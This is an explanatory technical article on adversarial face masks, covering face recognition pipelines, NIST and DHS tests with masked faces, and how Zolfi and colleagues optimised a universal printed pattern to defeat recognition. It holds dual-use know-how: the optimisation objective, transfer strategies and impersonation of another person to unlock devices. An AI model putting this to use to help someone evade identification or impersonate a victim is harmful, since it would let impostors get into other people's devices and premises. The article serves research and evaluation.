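# Adversarial Face Masks: Printed and 3D-Printed Masks Against Face Recognition

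## How face recognition works and what a mask changes

An adversarial face mask is a covering of cloth, paper or 3D-printed material, with a pattern or shape computed to make a face recognition system fail to recognise the wearer or take the wearer for another person. The idea comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often only slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets them wrong. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, lists the printed eyeglass frames that Sharif and colleagues presented in 2016 among the first such attacks to work in the physical world. Stickers, hats and make-up followed. During the COVID-19 pandemic, when a covered mouth and nose drew little attention, Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Mask*, put a computed pattern on a fabric face mask. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective Adversarial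 Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, then 3D-printed textured pieces that volunteers wore pasted to their faces, a method they call AT3D.

### From the camera to a match

Zolfi and colleagues divide a fully automated system into five steps. First, a camera records a stream of frames. A face detector then searches each frame and crops out the faces. Next, an alignment step shifts and scales each crop so that the eyes, nose and mouth sit in standard positions. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, report that the accuracy of one well-known model, FaceNet, rose from 98.87% to 99.63% on a standard benchmark with better alignment.

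In the fourth step, a neural network turns the aligned image into an embedding, a list of numbers. The network has been trained to place embeddings of the same person close together and those of different people far apart. The input images are small, 112 by 112 pixels for the models in *Adversarial Mask*. Finally, the system compares the new embedding with enrolment templates, the stored embeddings of known people. A template usually combines several photographs; Zolfi and colleagues averaged the embeddings of five images per person in their digital tests.

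Face recognition systems compare faces in two ways. Verification is a one-to-one comparison, such as a phone checking whether the face in front of it matches its owner's. In identification, the comparison is one-to-many. A surveillance system, for example, compares a passer-by's face with those of everyone on its list and accepts the best match only if its score is high enough.

An adversarial mask targets the embedding step. It is meant to let face detection and alignment work normally but make the network produce the wrong embedding. Some measures of success assume this. *Adversarial Mask*, for example, calculates its recognition rate only over frames in which the detector found a face.

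### Cosine similarity and the threshold

Most current systems score a comparison by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings a and b point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The numerator is the dot product, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. The score ranges from −1, when the vectors point in opposite directions, to 1, when they point in the same direction, and is 0 when they are perpendicular. If the score exceeds the verification threshold, the system treats the two faces as the same person.

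Suppose embeddings had two numbers instead of several hundred, and Anna's template were (3, 4). A new photograph of her gives (4, 3). The dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. A photograph of a stranger gives (−3, 4), which also has length 5. The dot product with Anna's template is −9 + 16 = 7, so the similarity is 7/25 = 0.28. With a threshold of 0.38, Anna's photograph passes and the stranger's fails.

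The threshold of 0.38 comes from Zolfi and colleagues, who digitally added various masks to photographs of 1,000 people. They chose the threshold that gave a false acceptance rate of 1%, meaning that the system wrongly accepted one in a hundred comparisons between different people. They thought this suitable for a surveillance camera. An operator who is more worried about impostors will raise the threshold and tolerate more false rejections, in which the system turns away the right person.

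A similarity score means little without the model's threshold, and thresholds differ a good deal between models. In *RobFR*, a benchmark of attacks on face recognition, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) tuned the threshold of each of 15 models on a standard set of photographs. They report the thresholds as squared distances d. Converted to cosine similarity (1 − d/2), the thresholds range from about 0.16 to 0.46. The stranger's score of 0.28 would count as a match on nine of the 15 models.

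The chosen false acceptance rate can also determine whether an attack works. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which 3D masks often passed at the thresholds those studies used. In a later study, two commercial systems rejected custom silicone masks of eight people at a false acceptance rate of 0.01%.

### Dodging and impersonation

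An attacker may aim at either dodging or impersonation. In dodging, the wearer tries to avoid being recognised, so the similarity to their own template has to fall below the threshold. In impersonation, the wearer tries to be accepted as a chosen other person, so the similarity to that person's template has to rise above the threshold. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* (Zheng, Fan and colleagues, 2021), which used stickers on the forehead, treats both as the same optimisation with the sign of the cosine similarity reversed. Dodging serves someone who wants to get past surveillance, whether to hide a crime or to protect their privacy, while impersonation serves someone who wants to open another person's phone or door.

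Researchers generally regard impersonation as harder than dodging. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey, gives the usual reason, which is that being mistaken for anybody at all should take less change to a face than being mistaken for a particular person. Anna dodges recognition if her embedding leaves her neighbourhood in almost any direction, but to pass as Ben she needs it to land in his neighbourhood, which is a tiny part of the space. For embeddings of 512 numbers, a common length, the cosine between two random directions scatters around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.04, so a random push would practically never reach a cosine of 0.38 with a chosen template. Real embeddings are not random, but false acceptance rates also show how rarely one person matches another by chance. At a rate of 1%, 99 out of 100 comparisons between different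 people fall below the match threshold without anyone wearing a disguise.

The rule that impersonation is harder than dodging has an exception in the *RobFR* benchmark. Yang and colleagues call impersonation harder, but they also measured the smallest pixel change needed for each goal when the attacker had full access to the model. The median change was smaller for impersonation on 14 of the 15 models. On one of these, a ResNet50, the most efficient attack needed 0.79 units for dodging and 0.55 for impersonation. A likely explanation is the low similarity threshold, about 0.19 for that model. Two photographs of the same person score far above it, while photographs of two different people score not far below it. An attacker with full access can easily find which way to change the pixels, so the difficulty depends only on how far the score has to move.

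These changes were spread over a whole digital image, which no mask wearer can do. A mask also makes dodging easier relative to impersonation, because any covering moves the wearer away from their own template but does nothing in particular to bring them closer to Ben's. So the claim that impersonation is harder probably holds for masks, especially against an unfamiliar model, though it may not hold in every case.

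A mask that succeeds at impersonation may still fail at dodging. In the toy example, suppose Ben's template is (4, −3), at right angles to Anna's, and a mask changes Anna's embedding to (7, 1). Its similarity to Ben's template is 25/(5 × 7.07) = 0.71, well over the threshold, and its similarity to her own is the same. A one-to-one check would accept her as either person. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, call such pictures multi-identity samples and found some even among unaltered photographs. When they tested altered images on models they had not used to compute the alterations, most of the images that impersonated the victim also matched the attacker. If Anna opens a door as Ben, a later search may therefore still match the picture taken there to her.

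### What the attacker knows about the model

An adversarial perturbation is the change an attacker makes to the input. In the classic digital case, it is faint noise over the whole picture, too weak for a person to notice. On a mask, it is a visible print or relief confined to the covered area, and it has to keep working when printing alters its colours, the material bends, the light changes and the head turns. In both cases, the attacker usually finds the perturbation by optimisation, repeatedly calculating how each small change would shift the similarity score and adjusting the perturbation in the useful direction.

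That calculation requires access to the model's internals. The attacker has this access in a white-box attack, which NIST defines as one made with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most submit images and see the results. NIST considers white-box tests useful mainly for finding out how a system performs against a worst-case adversary, and considers black-box attacks more practical. Attacks on a commercial system or an unknown camera network are nearly always black-box.

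Attackers usually get around this problem through transfer, which means computing the pattern on a substitute model they can inspect and hoping it also works on the target. It often does, because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries, but the pattern is less effective on the target, by an amount that varies. In a simulation by Yang and colleagues, a respirator-shaped AT3D piece computed on the model ArcFace made ArcFace accept the wearer as the target person in 91% of cases. The same design succeeded in about 22% of cases on another research model, CosFace, and in about 50% on a commercial service. A white-box figure such as the 91% is therefore best read as an upper limit on how well the attack would work against a model the attacker can't inspect.

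An attack that fools older models may fail against newer ones. According to Zheng and colleagues, the 2016 eyeglass frames fooled models trained to distinguish at most 143 people, but later tests found the method ineffective against embedding models trained on tens of thousands of people.

A tailored pattern is computed for one person from that person's photographs, while a universal pattern is a single design meant to work for anyone. Because a universal pattern doesn't have to be computed again for each wearer, it is the only kind that could sensibly be sold as a finished product. Zolfi and colleagues made a universal pattern for dodging by optimising it over photographs of 100 people at once.

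### Three objects called masks

The evidence concerns three different objects, and results for one do not carry over to the others.

Printed masks are made of fabric or paper, cut like a medical mask, and cover the nose, mouth and chin. The best-known example, from *Adversarial Mask*, is designed to keep the system from recognizing the wearer (dodging). *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey, discusses it alongside SASMask, which searches for a realistic-looking mask style that makes the system accept the wearer as someone else. Depth and infrared sensors can expose flat prints in systems that include liveness detection, which checks that a live, undisguised face is in front of the camera.

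The AT3D pieces have relief as well as colour. They come in three outlines: one around the eyes like a pair of glasses, one that adds the nose, and one like a respirator. Yang and colleagues computed the pieces' shape and texture with a 3D morphable model, which describes any face by a few hundred adjustable coefficients, so the result stays close to a plausible human face. The pieces are less convenient than a cloth mask because, as *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) points out, they need specialised 3D printing and a precise fit to the face.

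Replica masks copy a real person's face and are not optimised against a model. If a system accepts one, it is because the copy is good. For *UiAs* (2026), a paper on detecting such masks with wireless signals, participants wore high-fidelity 3D masks of enrolled users and tried to unlock phones and tablets from four manufacturers. Depending on the device, between 37% and 83% of 30 attempts succeeded. Replicas can also be flexible. *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (2025) describes thin nylon masks that are printed with the target's face and follow the shape of the wearer's head. Like the mask in *Adversarial Mask*, these are patterned cloth, but they count as replicas because the pattern is a picture of a real person's face.

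The literature does not always separate spoofing from adversarial attacks. Kilany and Mahfouz, for example, classify physical artefacts such as 3D masks and eyeglasses as spoofing and use "adversarial" only for imperceptible noise. An adversarial mask falls between their categories because it is a visible physical object whose pattern comes from an attack on a model.

### Hiding and misleading

A mask can change the embedding in two ways. It hides the mouth, the chin and part of the nose, which leaves the network with less information about the wearer's face. It can also add misleading features, shapes and colours that the network processes as parts of a different face. A plain blue medical mask mostly hides features, while a replica mask mostly adds misleading ones. An adversarial print does both, and the question is how much the pattern adds to the effect of the cloth alone.

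*Adversarial Mask* roughly separates the effect of covering the face from the effect of the printed pattern for one ArcFace model. With templates that included artificially masked photographs, bare faces scored about 0.68 on average against their own template. Faces with a digitally added blue mask scored about 0.55, still well above the 0.38 that the same team later used as its threshold. Unoptimised masks showing the lower half of an ordinary male or female face lowered the score to about 0.45, and the optimised pattern lowered it to about 0.1. Printing any face therefore accounts for some of the drop, but the optimisation accounts for most of it, at least in this white-box simulation. When people later walked past a camera, the system recognised them about as often in a mask of randomly coloured pixels as in a plain blue one, so a busy print alone is not enough to mislead it.

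How much covering the face lowers the score depends on the templates. When Zolfi and colleagues built them from bare faces only, the blue mask alone lowered the score to about 0.40, very close to the threshold. Adding masked photographs to the templates recovered much of that loss, and systems trained to handle covered faces may recover more. A fair test of an adversarial print therefore compares it with a plain mask of the same cut, on a system that handles plain masks well. Anyone who compares it only with the bare face will attribute the cloth's effect to the pattern.

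## Evaluations of face recognition with ordinary masks

In 2020, airports and employers needed to check the identity of people in face masks without asking them to remove the masks. Two US government bodies, NIST and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), measured how well existing systems recognised masked faces, and researchers organised competitions on the same problem in 2021. Most of these evaluations report a false rejection rate, which is the share of comparisons between two pictures of the same person that a system wrongly rejects. This rate is the baseline for dodging because it gives the chance that a wearer would have escaped recognition in an ordinary mask.

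### NIST's tests with digital masks

Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, tested 89 algorithms that developers had submitted before the pandemic, without masks in mind. The test used 6.2 million photographs of about a million people. The reference pictures were portraits from applications for immigration benefits, and the new pictures were webcam photographs from US border crossings. Software drew a plain mask on each border picture, varying its shape, its colour and how much of the nose it covered. Each algorithm then compared the masked picture with the unmasked portrait, at a threshold that would accept one impostor in 100,000 on unmasked pictures.

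The most accurate algorithms wrongly rejected about 0.3% of unmasked travellers. With a mask reaching nearly to the eyes, which hid around 70% of the face, they rejected about 5%. Many others that had rejected fewer than 1% of bare faces now rejected between 20% and 50%. Three algorithms from late 2019 illustrate the spread, here with wide, light-blue masks:

| Algorithm | No mask | Nose uncovered | Usual height | Nearly to the eyes |
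|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepglint | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| Dahua | 0.4% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 20.3% |
| Idemia | 1.1% | 20.5% | 64.7% | 69.7% |

The Deepglint and Dahua algorithms were practically equal on bare faces but not on masked ones, so accuracy without a mask is a poor guide to accuracy with one. If someone had tested an adversarial print on this Idemia algorithm, the wearer would have evaded recognition about two times in three even if the pattern had no effect.

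Wide masks also caused about twice as many false rejections as rounder N95-type masks. Most algorithms made more errors with black masks than with light-blue ones, for reasons Ngan and colleagues could not identify. A plain control mask should therefore match the adversarial mask in shape and overall colour as far as possible.

When only the new picture showed a mask, most algorithms' false acceptance rates fell slightly, usually by less than a factor of two. An ordinary mask therefore helps with dodging but does not generally help with impersonation.

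By November, developers had begun to adapt. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, added 65 algorithms submitted since mid-March, for a total of 152. With masks, the median false rejection rate was about 25% lower for the new algorithms than for the old ones. That figure compares two different sets of algorithms, and some individual developers improved by as much as a factor of ten. In slides on the same tests, NIST (2020) gave an example where the rate fell from 43% before the pandemic to 5% in July 2020.

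The best algorithms of November 2020 rejected 2.4% to 5% of masked faces, compared with 0.3% to 0.5% of unmasked ones. Ngan and colleagues compared the rates for masked faces to the state of the art on unmasked faces in mid-2017. Some of the new algorithms that did well on unmasked faces rejected 10% to 40% of masked ones.

NIST continued the evaluation after that report. The test has received 263 submissions and was renamed in July 2023, according to Neurotechnology's *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, a vendor's page about its own ranking. The 2020 error rates are probably higher than those of current algorithms, since developers have had years to train for masks. They are still a suitable comparison for the adversarial masks of 2021 to 2023, which researchers tested on models about as old as the algorithms in the 2020 evaluation.

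### Volunteers in real masks

NIST used digital masks that software tailored to each face, though a few did not fit realistically. In 2020, DHS instead had 582 volunteers walk one at a time through a mock airport checkpoint at a test site in Maryland. It tested six camera systems and 13 matching algorithms. According to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition up to 96 percent accurate with masks*, the median combination of camera system and algorithm identified about 77% of masked volunteers, and the best identified 96%.

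The Department of Homeland Security's science directorate (DHS S&T, 2020) also describes a more controlled set of 5,820 photographs. Each volunteer posed for two cameras without a mask, then in a black surgical mask, a blue surgical mask, a white KN95 and a mask of their own.

The following year's test had 601 volunteers and 50 combinations of camera and algorithm. Each combination had less than five seconds per person and no staff to help. Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally 2021 results show accuracy gains* gives average identification rates of 95% without masks and 86% with them. The size of the apparent rise from 77% to 86% is uncertain because it compares a median with an average and the two tests used different sets of systems, though NIST's results also show improvement.

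Three quarters of all errors in 2021 occurred while the system was taking the photograph, and the rest occurred in matching. If a camera never obtains a usable picture, the wearer escapes recognition regardless of what is on the mask. DHS counted such cases as failures, whereas Zolfi and colleagues excluded frames without a detected face from their recognition rate, so the DHS percentages can't be compared directly with theirs for adversarial masks.

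The baseline also varies between groups of people. AFCEA's *DHS Testing Shows Masks Complicate Racial Picture on Facial Recognition* (2021) reported from a talk by DHS officials that 32 of 60 systems tested in 2020 reached a 95% success rate for white volunteers without masks, but only 22 did so for Black volunteers. Masks widened the racial gap even in the better systems. In a small trial of an adversarial mask, each participant should therefore also walk past the camera in a plain mask. Otherwise, researchers can mistake an effect of the group's composition for an effect of the adversarial pattern.

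### Training on masked faces

Most developers adapted by including masked faces in the training data. Few large collections showed the same people with and without masks, so developers used software to add the masks. *Masked Face Recognition Challenge* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes one such procedure. A program estimates the face's 3D shape from an ordinary photograph and flattens its surface into a 2D map. It then blends an image of a mask into the map and wraps the result back onto the face. During training, the network has to give this picture an embedding close to those of the same person's bare face, which encourages it to rely on features that the mask leaves visible.

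Deng and colleagues tested face recognition on photographs of 6,964 people, each with one masked and two unmasked pictures. At a false acceptance rate of one in 10,000, a 100-layer ArcFace network recognised 69.1% of the masked faces. Retraining it with masks on 10% of the training pictures raised this to 77.3%. With a larger training set, the same change raised the rate from 75.6% to 83.7%. Recognition of unmasked faces fell by only about half a percentage point.

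Using a deeper network also helped. With the same training data, an 18-layer network recognised 47.9% of the masked faces and a 100-layer network recognised 69.1%. By mid-August 2021, the best competition entry had recognised 89.0% of them and also beat the organisers' baseline on unmasked faces.

*MFR 2021* (Boutros, Damer and colleagues, 2021) describes the other competition, which produced much lower error rates. For its test data, 47 people filmed themselves at home on three days, looking into a webcam and wearing whatever masks they had. The baseline was again a 100-layer ArcFace network with no special training for masks. At a false acceptance rate of 1%, it wrongly rejected 6.0% of the comparisons between a masked face and a bare-faced reference of the same person. The best of the 18 entries rejected 5.1%. It came from a company called TYAI, which had added masks to half its training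 pictures.

The looser threshold explains some, but probably not most, of the difference from Deng and colleagues' results. At a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, the baseline still rejected only 7.2%. Cooperative people facing a webcam are easier to recognise. Boutros and colleagues also excluded 4.4% of the comparisons because the face detector failed. If those failures were spread evenly, counting them as rejections would raise the baseline's error rate from 6% to about 10%.

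One team entered two 100-layer networks, one trained with added masks and one without. The network trained with masks rejected 5.68% of the comparisons at the looser threshold and 6.3% at the stricter one, while the other rejected 5.75% and 7.3%. These results fit the idea that training on masks helps most when the task is hard, but the evidence is weak because the training sets differed in other ways and the test had only 47 people.

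The 6.0% is a useful reference point for *Adversarial Mask*, because Zolfi and colleagues attacked a network of the same design and also set their threshold at a 1% false acceptance rate. Such a network can usually recognise a cooperative person in a plain mask. Recognition is harder when a camera films people walking down a corridor, so the effect of a plain mask still needs to be measured separately in that setting.

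### Relying on the eyes

A system can also ignore the covered part of the face. Ngan and colleagues sketch a system that first checks whether a picture contains a mask. It extracts features of the region around the eyes from every face, and also features of the whole face if there is no mask. It compares whole faces when both pictures are unmasked, and eye regions otherwise. The system needs no masked reference picture, since it can compute the eye features from an old passport photograph.

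Two entries in the competition that Boutros and colleagues ran used only the upper face. At a 1% false acceptance rate, they rejected 5.8% and 8.1% of the comparisons, while the baseline rejected 6.0%. At 0.1%, they rejected 8.3% and 17.7%, while the baseline rejected 7.2%. The cropped entries also used different networks and training methods, so cropping may not explain the whole difference, but the results don't support the idea that discarding the lower face is enough.

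Whether a system crops out the mask or is trained on masked faces could matter a great deal for an adversarial print on a medical-style mask. If the system keeps only the part of the image above the mask, the pattern never reaches the network. A network trained on whole faces with plain masks still processes the print, and its training doesn't guarantee that it will ignore an unfamiliar one. Cropping would not protect against a 3D-printed piece worn around the eyes.

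Since iOS 15.4, released in March 2022, Face ID has let owners of the iPhone 12 and later models unlock their phones while wearing a mask, by matching the area around the eyes. Boutros and colleagues saw device unlocking as one use for their competition, but their error rates do not apply to these phones because Face ID uses infrared images and a depth map, while the competition used ordinary webcam video.

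Developers have also tried to restore the hidden part of the face before matching it. *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* (2026) tests this with current image generators. In one experiment, the researchers had ChatGPT and Gemini remove the masks from pictures of 91 US senators and compared the results with real unmasked photographs taken at other times. They used thresholds with false acceptance rates from one in 100 to one in a million, and concluded that AI mask removal is not suitable for identification. This is unsurprising, because a generator can produce a plausible chin but the masked picture contains little information about the real one. Performance also differed by gender and race.

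### Enrolling people with masked photographs

A system's operator can compensate for masks without retraining the network, by changing the enrolment templates. Zolfi and colleagues tried this on a 100-layer ArcFace model that had no special design for masks. They took 100 people and built each person's template from five photographs, in two ways. One template averaged the embeddings of the bare-faced pictures only. The other also included a copy of each picture with a digital blue, black or white mask. They then compared other photographs of the same people with both templates:

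| Template | No mask | Blue mask | Black mask | White mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare faces only | 0.732 | 0.399 | 0.407 | 0.428 |
| Bare and masked faces | 0.682 | 0.547 | 0.549 | 0.561 |

With the bare template, the average under the blue mask was so close to the 0.38 threshold the team later used that many pictures probably fell below it. The mixed template raised that average by 0.148, while the average for unmasked faces fell by only 0.050.

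A small example shows why averaging masked and bare embeddings helps masked faces more than it hurts bare ones. Suppose Anna's bare photographs all have the embedding (1, 0) and her masked ones (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, so their similarity is their dot product, 0.6. Their average is (0.8, 0.4), which has a length of about 0.894. Its dot product with either embedding is 0.8, so its similarity to each is 0.8/0.894, or about 0.89. Using the average as the reference instead of the bare embedding therefore raises the masked photographs' similarity by 0.29 and lowers the bare photographs' by only 0.11. The loss is smaller because the cosine changes slowly when the angle between two vectors is small. In the real data, the gain under the blue mask was also about three times the loss.

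These tests only compare people with their own templates, so they don't show whether the mixed templates also raise the similarity scores of strangers. If they do, the operator would have to raise the threshold and lose part of the gain. Ngan and colleagues found a similar problem when the reference and the new picture both showed a mask. At an unchanged threshold, most algorithms accepted 10 to 100 times as many impostors, so a rate of one in 100,000 would become one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. The similarity between the masks probably raises the score even when the people are different. Algorithms from two developers, Idemia and Pensees, kept the rate roughly constant, so the effect is avoidable.

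The increase may be smaller for Zolfi and colleagues' mixed templates, which also contain bare faces. But wherever a system enrols people in masks, a test of impersonation needs a plain-mask control, just as a test of dodging does, because some impostors would be accepted even without a computed pattern on the mask.

For their own attack, Zolfi and colleagues computed the patterns against bare-face templates and then evaluated them against mixed ones. This made the test harder for the attacker because the system had an example of each person wearing a mask.

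### Plain masks and willing subjects

None of these evaluations included anyone who was trying to deceive the system. NIST's travellers were mostly looking at the camera, and the volunteers in the DHS tests and the webcam competition had no reason to hide. A person avoiding surveillance can look down or turn away, and the picture may be small and blurred. In those conditions an ordinary mask probably causes more false rejections than the 2.4% to 5% that NIST measured for the best algorithms. NIST's two 2020 reports also covered only one-to-one verification, so they are at best a rough guide to how masks affect a camera that searches a watchlist.

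The masks in these evaluations were not designed to defeat face recognition. NIST drew its masks in uniform colours, and Ngan and colleagues listed logos, patterns and masks "advertised to thwart face recognition" as untested. They suspected that patterned masks might make it harder for an algorithm to locate the face correctly. Some volunteers in the DHS tests and the webcam competition may have worn their own patterned masks, but nobody had optimised those patterns against a model.

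A low error rate on ordinary masks is limited evidence that a network can withstand an attack. A network may recognise 95% of people in the plain masks they happened to wear, but an attacker with access to it can search through millions of possible colour combinations for one on which it fails. Such a pattern would almost never turn up in a test with ordinary masks.

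## Simulation experiments with one printed pattern for any wearer

Zolfi and colleagues searched for the pattern on a computer because printing and photographing a new mask for every colour combination would be infeasible. Their program draws a trial pattern onto hundreds of existing photographs, measures how closely each masked face still matches the wearer, and changes the pattern to reduce the match. They wanted a pattern that would work on any face, remain effective when printed on fabric, and fool networks other than the one used to compute it.

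### Drawing the mask on a photograph

A mask curves around the cheeks and over the nose and looks narrower when the head turns, so a flat picture pasted over the lower face would represent it poorly. The program therefore first locates landmark points on the face, which it uses to place each pixel of the mask. A separate network then estimates the face's 3D shape from the single photograph. It stores the shape as a UV position map, a flat image in which each pixel corresponds to a fixed point on the face and holds that point's 3D coordinates.

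The program uses this map to lay the mask over the face and wrap the result back onto the head. Deng and colleagues used a similar method to add plain masks to training pictures.

Before combining the two layers, the program alters the mask at random. Small shifts and rotations imitate how a mask sits slightly differently each time someone puts it on. Changes in brightness and contrast, and added noise, imitate lighting and camera effects. A pattern that works only in one exact position then does badly on average, so the search moves away from it. *Adversarial Camouflage* describes this technique, called expectation over transformation, as the standard way to build attacks that work in the physical world.

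Earlier researchers who printed patterns on T-shirts modelled how cloth distorts, but Zolfi and colleagues left this out of their simulation because a mask keeps a fairly steady shape on the face. They also did not model how a printer shifts particular colours, though the random colour changes may cover part of that.

Every step of the drawing is differentiable, so the program can calculate how a small change to any mask pixel would affect the final similarity score. The mask has 60 by 112 pixels with three colour values each, or 20,160 numbers. One backward calculation through the network and the drawing steps gives a useful direction of change for all of them. Without this calculation, the program would have to test each number separately, which would take more than 20,000 evaluations for a single adjustment.

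### The quantity to minimise

The search looks for the pattern with the lowest value of

S + λ × TV

S measures how recognisable the wearers remain, TV measures how rough the pattern is, and λ is a weight that Zolfi and colleagues set to 0.1. The recognisability term is

S = average of (cos(f(masked photo), t) + 1) / 2

Here f is a recognition model that turns the masked photograph into an embedding, and t is the wearer's template on the same model. The average covers photographs of different people, the random shifts and lighting changes, and every model the attacker includes. The pattern starts white. At each step the program draws a new random batch of photographs of several people, so tailoring the pattern to one face helps little.

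Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, and adding 1 and halving the result converts it to a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a masked photograph has a similarity of 0.2 to the wearer's template on one model and 0.4 on another. The rescaled values are (0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.6 and (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7, and their mean is 0.65. If a change to the pattern moves the raw similarities to 0.3 and 0.1, the rescaled values become 0.65 and 0.55, and their mean falls to 0.60. The lower mean counts as an improvement, even though the first model now recognises the wearer slightly better. A pattern computed on several models therefore need not be the best one for any of them.

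The formula doesn't include a verification threshold, so the search keeps lowering the similarity even after it falls below 0.38 or any other cut-off. This makes sense for an attacker who doesn't know the operator's threshold.

TV stands for total variation. It compares each pixel p with its neighbours below and to the right:

TV = sum over all pixels of √((p − p_below)² + (p − p_right)²)

If a pixel has the value 0.8, the one below it 0.5 and the one to its right 0.4, the differences are 0.3 and 0.4, and the pixel contributes √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. A pixel in an area of uniform colour contributes nothing. Without this term, the search could produce a speckle of unrelated pixels, which would blur into a different pattern when printed and seen by a distant camera.

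Zolfi and colleagues give the range of TV as 0 to 1. A plain sum over 6,720 pixels could reach the thousands, so their program presumably divides by the number of pixels. Smoothness would then have little effect on the result, since a rise of 0.1 in TV adds only 0.01 to the total. The total still falls if S drops by more than 0.01, which corresponds to a drop of more than 0.02 in the average cosine similarity.

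### Results on the model under attack

For training, the team used 500 photographs from CASIA-WebFace, a public collection of face pictures, with five photographs of each of 50 men and 50 women. They tested the finished pattern on 200 other people from the same collection (about 20,000 pictures) and on 200 people each from two more collections, CelebA (about 6,000) and MS-Celeb (about 24,000).

Zolfi and colleagues used nine recognition networks. Eight were networks of 18, 34, 50 and 100 layers, with each size trained once with the ArcFace loss function, the formula that penalises a network's mistakes during training, and once with the CosFace loss function. The ninth had 100 layers and a newer loss function, MagFace. All nine are ResNets, convolutional networks that analyse an image through small local filters. The team first posted its results in November 2021 and presented them at ECML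 PKDD 2022, a European machine-learning conference, so the networks are typical of research systems around 2021.

The main test was white-box, meaning that the team computed the pattern on the 100-layer ArcFace network and tested it on the same network. Average similarity to the wearer's own template fell from about 0.7 with a bare face to about 0.1 with the computed pattern, compared with about 0.45 for masks showing an ordinary man's or woman's lower face. The pattern lowered similarity more than both ordinary-face masks for almost every test identity. In a separate run on about 10,000 pictures of 100 people, the network recognised the wearer in 0.4% of the pictures. This figure is more informative than the average, because similarity could in principle average 0.1 even if a sizeable group of people stayed above the threshold.

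To measure how much less effective a shared pattern is, Zolfi and colleagues also computed a tailored mask for each test identity. The tailored masks lowered the average similarity by only about another 0.1, to roughly zero, as expected for two unrelated people. This makes almost no practical difference at a threshold of 0.38. It could matter on a model with a much lower threshold, such as the 0.16 at the bottom of the range in the *RobFR* benchmark, because with an average of 0.1, pictures that score somewhat above average could still match the wearer. Tailored masks also help the attacker because a defender can't learn to spot one recurring design.

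A weakness of these digital results is that the same program drew the masks for training and testing, so any mistake it makes about how a mask looks on a face is present in both and cannot lower the score. Testing on new people shows that the pattern does not depend on the 100 faces used to compute it, but only a test with a printed mask can show whether it depends on the rendering program. The team later had 30 people wear a printed mask.

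### Transfer to other networks

On networks other than the one used to compute the pattern, the average similarities that Zolfi and colleagues report are higher than in the white-box test but still low:

| Pattern computed on | Tested on | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, 100 layers | same network | about 0.1 |
| ArcFace, 100 layers | ArcFace, 50 layers | 0.168 |
| ArcFace, 100 layers | ArcFace, 34 layers | 0.182 |
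| ArcFace, 100 layers | ArcFace, 18 layers | 0.282 |
| MagFace, 100 layers | same network | 0.065 |
| MagFace, 100 layers | CosFace, 100 layers | 0.200 |
| MagFace, 100 layers | ArcFace, 100 layers | 0.255 |

The closer two networks are in depth, the better a pattern computed on one works against the other. A pattern computed on networks of several depths at once was no better against any one network than a pattern computed for that network alone, but it did best across all of them together. An attacker who does not know the target network would choose this pattern.

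The pattern computed on MagFace worked very well on that network but transferred poorly to ArcFace, where the similarity was about four times as high. The team suggest that colour may be the reason, since the pattern's outline resembled those computed on ArcFace and CosFace but its colours were completely different. However, the networks may differ in more than their loss functions, because the team took ArcFace and CosFace from one earlier project and MagFace from another. Differences in training data could weaken transfer just as well.

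All the averages in the table are below 0.38, but the team set that threshold only for the 100-layer ArcFace network, so we can't tell from an average of 0.282 on the 18-layer network how many wearers would escape recognition. The networks are also similar to each other. All nine are ResNets, and eight come from a single source, whereas a research network and an unknown commercial product are likely to differ more. The results are good evidence that the pattern does not depend on one network, but much weaker evidence about face recognition in general.

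### Transfer to other people

A pattern computed on people from CASIA-WebFace worked about as well on two other photograph collections, with an average similarity of 0.128 on CelebA and 0.114 on MS-Celeb. But all three collections consist mainly of well-lit celebrity pictures from the web, with faces turned roughly towards the camera, so they differ far less from one another than from ceiling-camera footage.

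Zolfi and colleagues also computed one pattern from men only and another from women only. The men's pattern lowered the average similarity for women to 0.097, and the women's pattern lowered it for men to 0.145, both close to the result for the mixed pattern. So a pattern does not need to be computed from people of the wearer's sex, although the women's pattern transferred a little less well.

### Why one pattern can serve many faces

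A single design can hide people who look nothing alike partly because the alignment step makes the mask cover nearly the same part of the input for every wearer. The network therefore receives nearly the same lower face each time.

One pattern can also easily achieve dodging for many wearers, because each wearer's face embedding only has to move away from that wearer's own template. Two random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a large shift in almost any fixed direction moves nearly every wearer's embedding away from its template.

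In a simplified model, the uncovered part of Anna's face contributes a vector of length 1 that points straight at her template, and the mask adds a vector of length k at right angles to it. The similarity to her template is then 1/√(1 + k²). With k = 2 it is 1/√5, or about 0.45, which matches the average for the ordinary printed faces. With k = 10 it is 1/√101, or about 0.10, which matches the average for the computed pattern. The same mask vector has the same effect on Ben's similarity to his template, provided his template is also perpendicular to it. In this model, the optimisation finds a design to which the network responds much more strongly than to the uncovered part of the wearer's face.

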